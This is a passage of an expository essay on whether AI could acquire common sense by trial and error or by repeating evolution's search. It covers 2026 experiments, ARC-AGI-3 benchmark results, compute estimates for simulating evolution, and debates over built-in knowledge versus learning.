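Even when trial and error finds a good policy, the policy may not contain much of a world model. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that children come to understand physics by handling things. They trained a vision-language model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, on pictures of towers of two to four blocks. In one task, the top block was off-centre and the model had to say how far to move it to make the tower more stable. In others, it had to place a block from the floor or judge whether a tower would stand.

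For each picture, the interactive model gave 16 answers, and a formula scored each one by where the block ended up. A stable result could earn up to 20 points, with more points the closer the block was to the best position. For comparison, a supervised model of the same kind was trained on the correct answers. Both models centred the top block almost perfectly, averaging 20.00 points. When judging stability, the interactive model was right 94% of the time and the supervised model 97%.

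Neither learned much that carried over to new situations. A model that had learned to centre the top block scored about zero out of 20 when the misplaced block was on the floor, although the only other differences were a wider range of distances and a slightly different picture. On photographs of real wooden towers, the best interactive model was right 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and people did better than the model. The researchers could read a tower's stability from the network's internal numbers even before they trained the network. They suspect that a few pixels in the middle of the image are enough to reveal the answer, so being able to read stability from those numbers doesn't prove that the network understood towers.

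The difficulty here was that the model was scored on getting one number right, and it could do that with a shortcut from pixels to the number. The size of the search was not the problem, since the score reflected how close each answer was and the model found excellent answers. This result is consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which doesn't cover agents whose goals all lie one step ahead.

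The "interaction" was also much more limited than a child's play. In the main experiment the model saw one picture, gave one answer and never saw what happened to the tower. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tried a version that showed the model the results of two earlier actions before it answered, but training on this version did not transfer to the single-picture task either. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in the main experiments trained only small parts added to the network. One result suggested more general learning, because an older model that had learned to centre blocks needed less additional training to judge stability than a model that had not.

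### The cost of each try

A search can be impractical because it takes too many tries or because each try takes too much computation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, argue that the computation per try is the main obstacle for language models. A language model uses billions of parameters for every token and may write many tokens before it makes one move. Most puzzles have only a few possible moves, and a far smaller network can choose among them.

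They therefore used "scouts", networks with only about 10,000 parameters, to explore. Each scout learned a game from scratch by ordinary reinforcement learning on a computer without a graphics processor. A program turned the scout's games into text, and a language model learned to imitate them. The language model then practised the game itself and improved by reinforcement learning. The games included sliding boxes into place, small sudokus, and a 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube scrambled with up to three turns.

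A language model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.18 out of 1 before any training. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 0.38, and the method with scouts raised it to 0.86. On the Rubik's Cube with three turns, direct training reached 0.14 after 24 hours of GPU time, while training with scouts reached 0.90 after 9.6 hours. The scout's exploration took about ten minutes.

The scouts had no knowledge of language, objects or puzzles, but one type averaged 0.83 by itself. Blind trial and error was therefore feasible and efficient in these games. But the games are small worlds, and in most experiments the scouts received the true state as a grid of symbols. When scouts with a network suited to pictures received images of two of the games instead, they scored 0.94 and 0.90. This agrees with the theory that learning from images need not be much less efficient as long as they show the whole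 state.

The language model outperformed both types of scout on sudoku, scoring 0.97 compared with their 0.80 and 0.85. It still reached 0.98 after learning from a deliberately half-trained scout that succeeded 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the scout's games activate knowledge the language model already has, but the improvement may also come simply from a larger network getting more practice. The language model's skill extended somewhat beyond its training examples. A model trained on cubes with three turns solved 58% of those with four and 45% of those with five.

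### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The scouts had as many tries as they needed, whereas the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn a new game in about as few moves as a person. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, released 135 small turn-based games in March 2026 without instructions. Players know which actions are available but have to find out what these do and what counts as winning. The designers tried to make the games depend only on core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, so that nobody would benefit from knowing about keys or ladders.

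People do well at these games but not perfectly. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played games they had never seen, with one attempt at each. At least two people finished every game, which is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of them. In the 25 games for which the foundation published full results, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, but only two of 14 completed one of the hardest.

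A system's score depends on how many moves it needs. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for each completed level is

$$\left(\frac{\text{moves by a typical person}}{\text{moves by the AI}}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 1.15. The typical person is the median player, or the slower of the two in the middle. A system that takes twice as many moves gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The formula severely penalises blind search, but it ignores any thinking or calculation between moves.

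The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Scoring was slightly stricter then because it compared models with the second-best player. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

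By late November, three companies had models scoring above 97% on ARC Prize's published list of results. The scores under standard conditions come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which covers the foundation's results for the year.

| Model | Standard conditions | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

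The gap between the columns has caused some argument. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the surrounding software for GPT-6 Astra's higher result. Such software can distort a test. In an experiment with Duke University that The Decoder describes, an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written special software and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But the software behind the higher scores in the table contains no strategy for any game. Under standard conditions, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With the additional software, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, shortened when it gets too long.

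People playing these games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the higher score seems the fairer one to compare with theirs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under standard conditions.

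These results count against the claim that learning by trial and error must take an unmanageable number of tries. GPT-6 Astra built a small world model of each game from a few actions and used it to choose the next ones. It wrote down the game's rules as short logical statements, invented its own shorthand for the state, and used both to plan its moves. This took an enormous amount of calculation, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000.

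The games are still far simpler than a kitchen. They take place on a grid, in turns, and nothing happens while the player is choosing a move. A robot reaching for a cup has less time to decide and must first find the cup in a camera image. The models had also been trained on a large part of what people have written before they played their first game, so it is hard to credit their success to trial and error.

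### Experience and head starts

The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton think that AI is about to rely less on human knowledge and more on trial and error. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that AI developers are running out of high-quality human data, and that a system which imitates people can't make discoveries that people haven't made. In their view, an agent that learns by acting has neither limit. It generates new experience as long as it keeps acting, and that experience becomes more useful as the agent improves and attempts harder things.

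Silver and Sutton expect such agents to learn over months or years rather than in short conversations. The agents' rewards would come from measurable effects in the world, such as a student's exam results or a person's heart rate, not only from a human judge who rates an answer before anyone has tried it. The agents would also learn world models that predict the effects of their actions. This would combine prediction with trial and error, which are separate in the argument's premises.

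One of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated about a hundred million more through reinforcement learning, using a proof checker to check which ones were valid. It therefore had about a thousand times as many proofs from its own experience as from people.

AlphaProof also supports the main objection to their case, that recent successes of reinforcement learning begin with pretrained models. Its hundred thousand human proofs were a small part of its data, but they came first, when the search was hardest. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes earns a reward. In the lock example, a learner that is right one time in ten at each step will never see a reward, while one that is right nine times in ten will see many on its first day.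 A small amount of human data can therefore determine whether a system learns from the much larger amount of experience that follows.

Some results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. A language model with 3 billion parameters solved none of the sudokus before training, and direct reinforcement learning raised its success rate only to 6%. A larger model from the same family went from 8% to 74%. The pattern was less clear in other games. In the box-sliding game with one box, the larger model improved only from 35% to 43%.

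Dreamer and the scouts are the best counterexamples, since both learned difficult games without pretraining. But they had a simulator that allowed millions of tries, and often a designer had decided which steps deserved a reward. So far, the systems that learned from scratch have each mastered one game or one narrow group of tasks. All the systems that cope with unfamiliar games in a few moves learned from people first. Silver and Sutton can reply that pretraining is only a convenient start, which later systems might replace with experience, and nothing in the theory rules this out.

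A robot that had to learn about kitchens from scratch could not practice faster than real time unless someone had already built an accurate simulator. Dreamer needed 58 days of play to learn one chain of tools. Without a simulator, a robot that needed as much practice would spend those 58 days in a real kitchen and break cups as it learned.

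## Whether a computer could repeat evolution's search

Evolution produced common sense by trial and error. Organisms varied at random, some left more offspring than others, and after several hundred million years some animals could cope with objects, places and one another. No designer rewarded partial progress. This suggests that a machine could also develop common sense by searching, but the strength of the evidence depends on how lucky evolution was and how much computing a repeat would take.

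### The existence proof

Moravec compared the case with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought animals and people show the same about intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke this kind of argument into steps. In one version, engineers repeat the search on a computer:

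1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to run as much selection as led to humans.

Therefore people will before long be able to evolve human-level intelligence on computers.

Another version of the argument drops the claim about fast computers and assumes instead that a problem evolution could solve without extreme luck can't be extremely difficult for engineers, whatever method they use. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumption needs its own evidence. Someone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need evolution as a premise, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution never would.

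Common sense is an easier target than human-level intelligence, so the argument should apply to it at least as well. The argument counts heavily against the strong conclusion that no amount of data and computing power would be enough, because natural selection is a physical process and a large enough computer could presumably simulate it. It is much weaker against the fifth premise, which is only that trial and error cannot succeed in feasible time.

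### How lucky was the Earth?

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the evolution of intelligence on Earth does not show that it was likely. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone who asks how likely it was lives on a planet where it evolved. If the lower figure is right, engineers might have to simulate an enormous number of planets to produce intelligence once.

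Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, as Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in one of those rooms after heads and had a 1% chance of it after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for there being many people. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, so the two factors cancel and heads and tails end up equally likely.

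On the self-sampling assumption, the existence of humans is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because all evolved intelligent beings find that it evolved on their planet. On the self-indication assumption, it is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the optimistic one becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the pessimistic one, and no realistic evidence from biology could reverse that. Many people will think this reasoning proves too much, because it also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, as long as that idea starts with any nonzero probability.

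Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence that selection effects can't explain away. Human observers had to have intelligent ancestors, but they could have existed even if octopuses had never evolved intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

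This makes it unlikely that the path from a simple nervous system to a clever animal required extraordinary luck. The nervous system itself may still have required it, since all these animals inherited theirs from a common ancestor. Shulman adds, in slides on the subject, that this ancestor's brain design may by chance have been unusually easy to extend.

The timing of evolution provides a different kind of evidence. Suppose intelligence required *n* hard steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is then proportional to *tⁿ*. Earth will probably stay habitable for a little over a billion more years, so humans appeared after about 80% of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolved, the share on which it appeared that early is

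$$0.8^{n},$$

which is 21% for seven steps and about 0.1% for thirty. There were therefore probably not many hard steps, and ordinary evolution must have done the rest. But the calculation can't show how hard each step was. The physicist Brandon Carter even took the late arrival of humans as a sign that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for it to evolve should match the lifetime of a star, so he thought the typical time was probably far longer and that Earth was lucky.

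Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the existence proof still holds, with strong support under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption. The case is better for common sense than for human-level intelligence. They worry that the design of an octopus's brain may be impossible to build up into a human one, but a machine that handled objects as well as an octopus or a crow would already have much of what common sense requires.

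### What the search would cost

The best-known estimate of evolution's cost comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might transform the economy. It counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications:

$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{21}\ \text{animals} \times 10^{4}\ \text{operations per second} = 10^{41}.$$

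The first figure is about 600 million years, rounded down. The other two describe tiny worms called nematodes, because the typical animal was very small for most of that time. Biologists estimate that between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive at any moment. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assumes 10,000 operations per second for each worm. All the nematodes together would perform 10²⁵ operations per second, slightly more than all human brains today.

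Shulman and Bostrom had instead estimated the number of neurons, starting with 10²⁴ for insects and raising this tenfold to 10²⁵ to allow for other animals. They estimated that simulating a billion years of activity in these neurons within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over the year. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

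Training runs are far smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the New York Times put the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ calculations. The largest known run listed by the research institute Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Cotra's figure is about 10¹⁴ times the Astra run. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate the gap would close in 20 years, but part of the growth comes from spending more money on each run, and spending can't keep growing for that long. If runs grew only as fast as ordinary computers were improving when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, tenfold every 6.7 years, closing the gap would take about 94 years.

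Cotra also estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. GPT-6 Astra's training therefore took about a thousand times as much computation as a person needs to grow up and become an expert. Nearly all of the 10⁴¹ operations go into finding the brain that does the learning. Aiming for a simpler animal would save little computation, because Cotra assumes that nematodes computed at the same rate throughout evolution. A search that stopped at the animals of 300 million years ago would still take half as many operations.

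### Why the estimate could be badly wrong

The search could take much less computation than a full simulation of evolution, because natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Much of it went into other things, such as the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Animals that die young gain little from being able to learn, and lethal mutations keep recurring. Engineers could choose smaller populations, test directly for intelligence, and arrange the tests from easy to hard. They might also test an animal's competence without simulating its whole life.

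Shulman and Bostrom say that such savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If Cotra's total is right, 25 can't be, because it would leave only 10¹⁶ operations, which the fastest supercomputer of 2012 could do in about a second. Savings of five orders of magnitude would leave 10³⁶ operations, still a billion times as many as in the Astra run.

There are also reasons to think the estimate is too low. It includes the animals' nervous systems but leaves out the world they lived in, which a computer would have to simulate and evolution did not. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Alex Guzey's objection that nobody can know how the neurons should fire without also computing the surroundings that make them fire. How much computation this adds depends on how realistic the surroundings must be. *Revisiting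 the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists several corrections. By one estimate, simulating an environment would take too little computation to change the total. Simulating the entire Earth would raise the total to about 10⁴⁵ by a calculation based on thermodynamics, or to 10⁶⁰ if the simulation included every molecule. The selection effect could add as many as six orders of magnitude, because a typical planet might need more tries than Earth did.

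Cotra gave about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more than 10⁴¹ operations. Her other estimates, which assume methods closer to ordinary neural-network training, mostly fall between 10³¹ and 10³⁸. The evolutionary figure is best read as a rough ceiling. It shows that copying evolution directly would take far more computation than is available, but not how much a more efficient search would need.

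### How learning makes evolution's search easier

Evolution had an advantage that a plain search through genomes lacks, because many of the organisms it tested could learn. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed how much this can matter with a deliberately extreme example. An organism's brain has 20 possible connections, each either present or absent. That makes

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

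combinations. Exactly one of them helps the organism to reproduce, and having 19 of the 20 right is as useless as having none. Like the combination lock, the problem gives no hint of being close. Evolution without learning can only produce random organisms until one happens to be right.

Hinton and Nowlan then let some connections stay undecided. Each of the 20 genes says "present", "absent" or "leave it to learning". During its life, the organism tries random settings for the undecided connections, and keeps them if it hits on the good combination. Suppose that it has 1,000 tries and that all the settings fixed by its genes are right. Its chance of success then depends on how many settings are left to learn:

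| Settings left to learning | Combinations to try | Chance of success in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% |
| 8 | 256 | 98% |
| 5 | 32 | almost 100% |

With learning, fitness rises gradually toward the isolated peak. An organism with ten correct genes and ten undecided ones is far more likely to succeed than one with five correct genes, so it leaves more offspring, and correct genes spread. As Houghton puts it in a commentary, learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

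Getting onto the slope is also much easier than hitting the peak. Suppose each of the 20 genes starts out undecided half the time, right a quarter of the time and wrong a quarter of the time. A single wrong gene rules out success. The chance of having no wrong genes is (3/4)²⁰, or about one in 315, compared with about one in a million for getting every gene right when none can be left undecided.

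The organism doesn't pass on what it learns through its genes, so its offspring inherit the undecided genes as undecided and have to learn those settings again. Biologists call this influence of learning on evolution the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the population found the good combination after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never solved the problem. Sexual reproduction was part of the difficulty without learning, because even if an organism had all 20 genes right, mating with an ordinary partner usually broke up the combination.

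The last few settings tended to stay undecided, because an organism can find them in a few tries and gains almost nothing from inheriting them. If real brains evolved in a similar way, one would expect animals to be born with part of what they need and to learn the rest quickly, even in an environment that never changes.

The example reduces the number of organisms more than the number of tries. A thousand organisms with a thousand tries each make a million tries in a single generation, about as many as there are combinations. In nature this still saves a lot of time and energy, because a try takes much less of both than growing a new animal. On a computer, the tries also take computation. Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ already includes them, because it counts everything that animals' nervous systems did during their lives. The Baldwin effect therefore doesn't lower the figure, though it may help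 to explain why evolution's search succeeded at all.

Hinton and Nowlan admit that the problem is unrealistic. They also assume that an organism can recognise the good combination when it finds it, an ability that must have evolved earlier. If evolution could reach good brains by small, useful steps, learning was less important. They note that evolution's success can't settle how much learning mattered, since nobody knows how its search would have gone without learning.

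### Selecting networks for how well they learn

In 2026, two researchers tested a related prediction, that selection should produce networks that learn fast. They trained each network in a population briefly on a task, then chose the best performers as parents. The offspring inherited the connection strengths their parents had before training, with small random changes. This avoids the biologically unrealistic step in the experiments on compressed genomes, where what each generation learned went straight into the genome.

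One task was to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. After 2,000 generations, the selected networks kept it up for an average of 5 steps before any training, no better than the 7 steps of untrained networks. Ordinary evolution, which selected networks for balancing the pole without training, reached 1,000 steps. Still, the networks that averaged 5 steps chose the same direction as successful networks in a given situation more often than chance would predict.

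The other task was to learn which attributes belong to which things, for example that a canary can fly. Here too, selection did not improve the networks' performance before training, but it did make them learn much faster. A network without selection needed an average of 1,597 rounds of training to get more than 99% of the answers right, while one from the 4,000th generation needed 148.

The tasks were small enough to run on a laptop, and the researchers measured the gain in speed only on the second one. They also selected and tested the networks on the same material, so the networks may have become good at learning those facts and nothing else. With 100 networks, 4,000 generations and 100 rounds of training per network, selection used about 40 million rounds to save each later learner about 1,450, so it reduces total training only after some 28,000 learners have used it. A species can have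 that many members, but an AI company can use less computation by training one network fully and copying it. Animals can't copy what their parents learned in this way, so evolution would favour fast learning for a reason that may not apply to engineers.

### Designing the learner instead

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes thinks that nobody will repeat evolution's search because people will design the learning algorithm themselves. Engineers who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics instead of running an automated search through generations of wings. Similarly, people invented all the well-known learning algorithms, and automated search has at most adjusted their settings.

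Byrnes expects this to continue because automated search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Such a program has to capture an enormous number of details about how trucks look, but a computer can test it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles, but testing it means letting it learn, which may take weeks on a supercomputer. If each candidate needed a month to build a world model from scratch, a search that tested one at a time would get through 120 in ten years. That might be enough to tune a few settings, but not to invent a new kind of learner. He adds that an algorithm found this way would probably also run slowly. For example, it might have to sort a list by multiplying matrices, because that is what neural networks do.

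If Byrnes is right, nobody needs to perform the 10⁴¹ operations to repeat evolution's search. But if people design the learner instead, the existence proof loses most of its force, because evolution's success is evidence about what blind search can find and much weaker evidence about what people can invent. Confidence in designed learners therefore has to come from how well they perform.

He identifies the weakest part of his own case as the possibility that a search might produce a system that starts with a lot of knowledge and can also keep learning by itself, using principles its designers don't understand. He doubted this would happen, partly because there is less pressure on a system to become good at learning answers it already knows. Language models have since partly done this. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games while playing them, using a procedure that came from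 training and that no engineer wrote down. The training took about 10²⁷ operations. People designed the network and the training method and supplied the text, so this is not a repeat of evolution. It does show that designed and discovered learning can be combined, with much less computation than Cotra's evolutionary figure would suggest.

### Preparing for what nobody foresaw

Even a well-designed learner that needs little compute might lack something that evolution provides. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning neglects situations nobody anticipated. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks, to which people can attach probabilities, from uncertainty that no one can quantify. Reinforcement learning deals mainly with risk. Its usual mathematics assumes that the agent will work in the same kind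 of world it trained in. Designers can vary the training situations, but only in ways they think of.

Lehman and colleagues contrast this with the zebra mussel, which reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Nothing in its ancestors' history had directly prepared it for those lakes, yet it spread rapidly and outcompeted native species. The researchers attribute such robustness to how evolution keeps producing different ways of living. These are in effect bets on the future, and unforeseen events eliminate the bad ones. Each new species also changes the surroundings of the others, so new problems keep arising. A lineage that has survived all this is likely to cope with the next surprise.

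The mussel is weaker evidence than it looks because of another selection effect: people notice the species that take over a lake and not the ones that die in the ballast tank. A mussel can also thrive in new water without predicting much about it, so its success is little evidence of a world model. A better example from the same paper is the driver who learned in the United States and can manage, with some discomfort, in Britain. But that driver uses knowledge mostly learned in one lifetime. Evolution supplied a brain that could learn it, and the question is whether training can supply something similar. Models solved the unfamiliar games in 2026, which suggests that it can to some extent, although the games' designers had kept them simple. Lehman and colleagues agree that machine learning could adopt evolution's approach, and they don't claim that only evolution can produce robust agents.

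But if they are right about where robustness comes from, evolution's search is harder to shorten. Shulman and Bostrom hoped to save computation by replacing nature with a simple environment built to reward intelligence. The designers of such an environment would have to think of the problems in advance, whereas in nature many problems came from other organisms evolving at the same time. A simulated world full of competing learners might also produce problems its designers didn't foresee, but nobody knows how large and varied it would have to be.

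## Building knowledge in or leaving it to be learned

If repeating evolution's search is impractical, a learner that needs a head start has to get it from somewhere else. For much of the history of AI, the obvious source was people, who already have common sense and can write some of it down. Researchers still disagree about how much to write down and in what form, and some think writing any down does more harm than good.

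### Cyc and the list of facts

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to build common sense into a computer by hand, in Texas in 1984. His staff used a formal language based on logic to write down facts that everyone knows but encyclopedias leave out, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. A program combined these statements to answer questions. For example, such a program can conclude that coffee has spilled if it is told that an open cup holds coffee only while upright and that the cup is lying on its side.

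In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017, after well over a thousand person-years, Cyc contained about 25 million statements and was still incomplete.

A story often told about Cyc shows one of the difficulties. The program contained the statement that people have no electrical parts. When the staff entered that a man named Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it inferred that Fred-while-shaving had electrical parts and generated a question about whether he was still a person. One more rule would fix this, but that rule would also have exceptions, as nearly all everyday generalisations do. For example, an open cup spills when it tips over, unless it is empty or the coffee in it has frozen.

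Lenat expected people to enter knowledge by hand only until Cyc contained enough to learn the rest from ordinary text, but it never learned that way on the scale he hoped for. Cyc also couldn't get the state of a scene from a picture, so the rule that a box tips when its centre of mass passes the edge was useless until someone entered how far the box stuck out. Cyc found paying customers in narrower fields, but Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted in a 2015 survey that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what it could do.

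Evolution can't have given animals anything like Cyc. Even at 100 bits each, Cyc's 25 million statements would take up 2.5 billion bits, about 40% of the capacity of the human genome. Cyc's disappointing record is therefore evidence against long lists of explicit facts, but it has little bearing on the short list of principles that Spelke thinks infants are born with.

### A few concepts to start with

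Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that machines should have something close to Spelke's list. They call it "start-up software", meaning abilities that children show early and use to learn everything else. One is intuitive physics, which lets infants track objects over time and discount physically implausible paths. Another is intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. Lake and colleagues regard both as models of causes. A child given a new toy has to learn only what is special about it, because physics still works the same way.

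Part of their evidence was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A well-known reinforcement-learning program practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as the professional player who set the human standard, who had practised for about two. Improved versions later came close to the human score, but they also needed the 924 hours. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, while the program would need retraining.

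Lake had already built a system of the kind they recommend, with Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum. It treated a handwritten character as a small program that draws strokes, and learned from 30 alphabets what strokes are usually like. Given one example of an unfamiliar character and asked to find the same character among 20, it was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. This was impressive for so little data, but its designers knew in advance that people make characters by moving a pen. Nobody has a comparably short description of how everything in a kitchen came about.

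Lake and colleagues take no position on whether children are born with the start-up software or learn it very early. A network that learned intuitive physics from video before its first task would satisfy them, so their proposal is compatible with LeCun's hope that machines will learn such things by watching.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants more knowledge built in from the start. In a 2018 essay, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, he listed ten candidates, including representations of objects, causality, paths and obstacles, and the distinction between a kind of thing and a particular example of it. He argued that AI already depends on innate structure more than its builders admit. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a method for searching through possible moves and the spatial assumptions of a convolutional network, but presented it as a program that mastered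 the game without human knowledge.

He is right that these are built in, but they don't show that the rest of his list has to be. The list is a proposal, and no system tests it as a whole. Some of it now looks learnable. Aw and colleagues' network could pick out objects after training on video from children's head cameras, although people wrote the procedure that turned its predictions into outlines.

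### A robot made of parts

For roboticists the question is partly one of cost. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2025), in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots*, start from what a general-purpose robot has to achieve. Its policy $\pi$ chooses each action on the basis of everything the robot has sensed and done so far, and the engineers want the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{w \in W} V(\pi, w)\,P(w).$$

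$W$ is the set of worlds the robot might encounter, $P(w)$ is the probability of world $w$, and $V(\pi, w)$ is the value of what happens when the robot follows policy $\pi$ in $w$. A "world" includes the situation, the robot's goal and the laws that govern what happens.

Suppose that the value is the chance of success. A hypothetical robot succeeds 95% of the time in the 100 kitchens where it trained, which account for 1% of the probability, and 40% of the time in all other kitchens. Its expected value is 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.40, or about 0.41, so its excellent record in familiar kitchens hardly affects the total.

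Methods for finding a good policy range from pure design to what Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez call evolution. At the design end, people write as much of the program as they can. This has worked for space missions, where the engineers understand the possible situations in detail, but nobody knows how to write explicit instructions for interpreting whatever images a household robot might receive. At the evolution end, people build a simulation of all the worlds that matter and let a general learning algorithm find a policy. If the robot will have to learn new things in its owner's home, the algorithm must also find a way for the robot to learn them.

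They think the evolution end would need an intractable amount of experience, whether from simulation or from recordings of people. One reason is the variety of objects. A good grip depends on an object's shape, surface, weight and material, and on the gripper. Tasks also have long horizons, meaning that the robot must consider many future actions to choose the present one. Before putting a box of sugar in the pantry, it may have to make room on a shelf, and it should avoid blocking the pantry door with other things. Driving is easier to divide up, because a driver who has chosen a route can concentrate on the next junction. Many facts are also hidden from view, such as which drawer holds the knife. A policy that uses only the latest camera image can't account for these facts, although much current work assumes that the image is enough.

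This is an engineer's version of the fifth premise, and it also applies to learning by imitation. The proposed remedy is to divide the robot's mind into parts that can learn separately. If a robot must handle 10 kinds of container, 10 kinds of lid and 10 kinds of contents, a learner that treats every combination as a new case has 1,000 cases to learn, while one that learns about containers, lids and contents separately has 30. Engineers would choose the parts, and most of the learning would happen before the robot left the factory. The robot would then learn the details of its new home, such as where the owner keeps the whisks.

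The robot would choose actions by planning with a world model and would replan whenever something unexpected happened. If the owner moves the mugs to another cupboard, the robot only has to correct one fact instead of relearning every routine that involves mugs.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez build in rather little about the world's content. They want the robot to represent three-dimensional space, and to represent objects as clumps of matter that tend to stay connected, which is nearly Spelke's principle of cohesion. They also recommend dividing the world model into variables that each depend on only a few others, without specifying what the variables are. For facts, they would consult large language models, which they describe as richer but fallible versions of the old knowledge bases. The robot can use a language model to get suggestions for where to look for tea, and use its own world model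 to rule out any that would not work.

The plan's weakness is that its parts interact. A full jar needs a firmer grip than an empty one, so a robot that has learned about containers and contents separately may still drop the full jar. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez rely on the planner to combine such constraints, which slows its decisions. They also acknowledge that learned policies already do substantially better than more heavily engineered ones at walking and skilled hand movements. Their case for structure is strongest for long tasks with many objects.

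### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against all these proposals is Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton says that researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding into programs, gained something in the short term, and then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power.

His first case is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, though there programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, researchers in the 1970s built systems with knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods did better with far less built-in knowledge and more computation. Early vision programs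 looked for edges or for shapes like cylinders, and deep learning replaced them.

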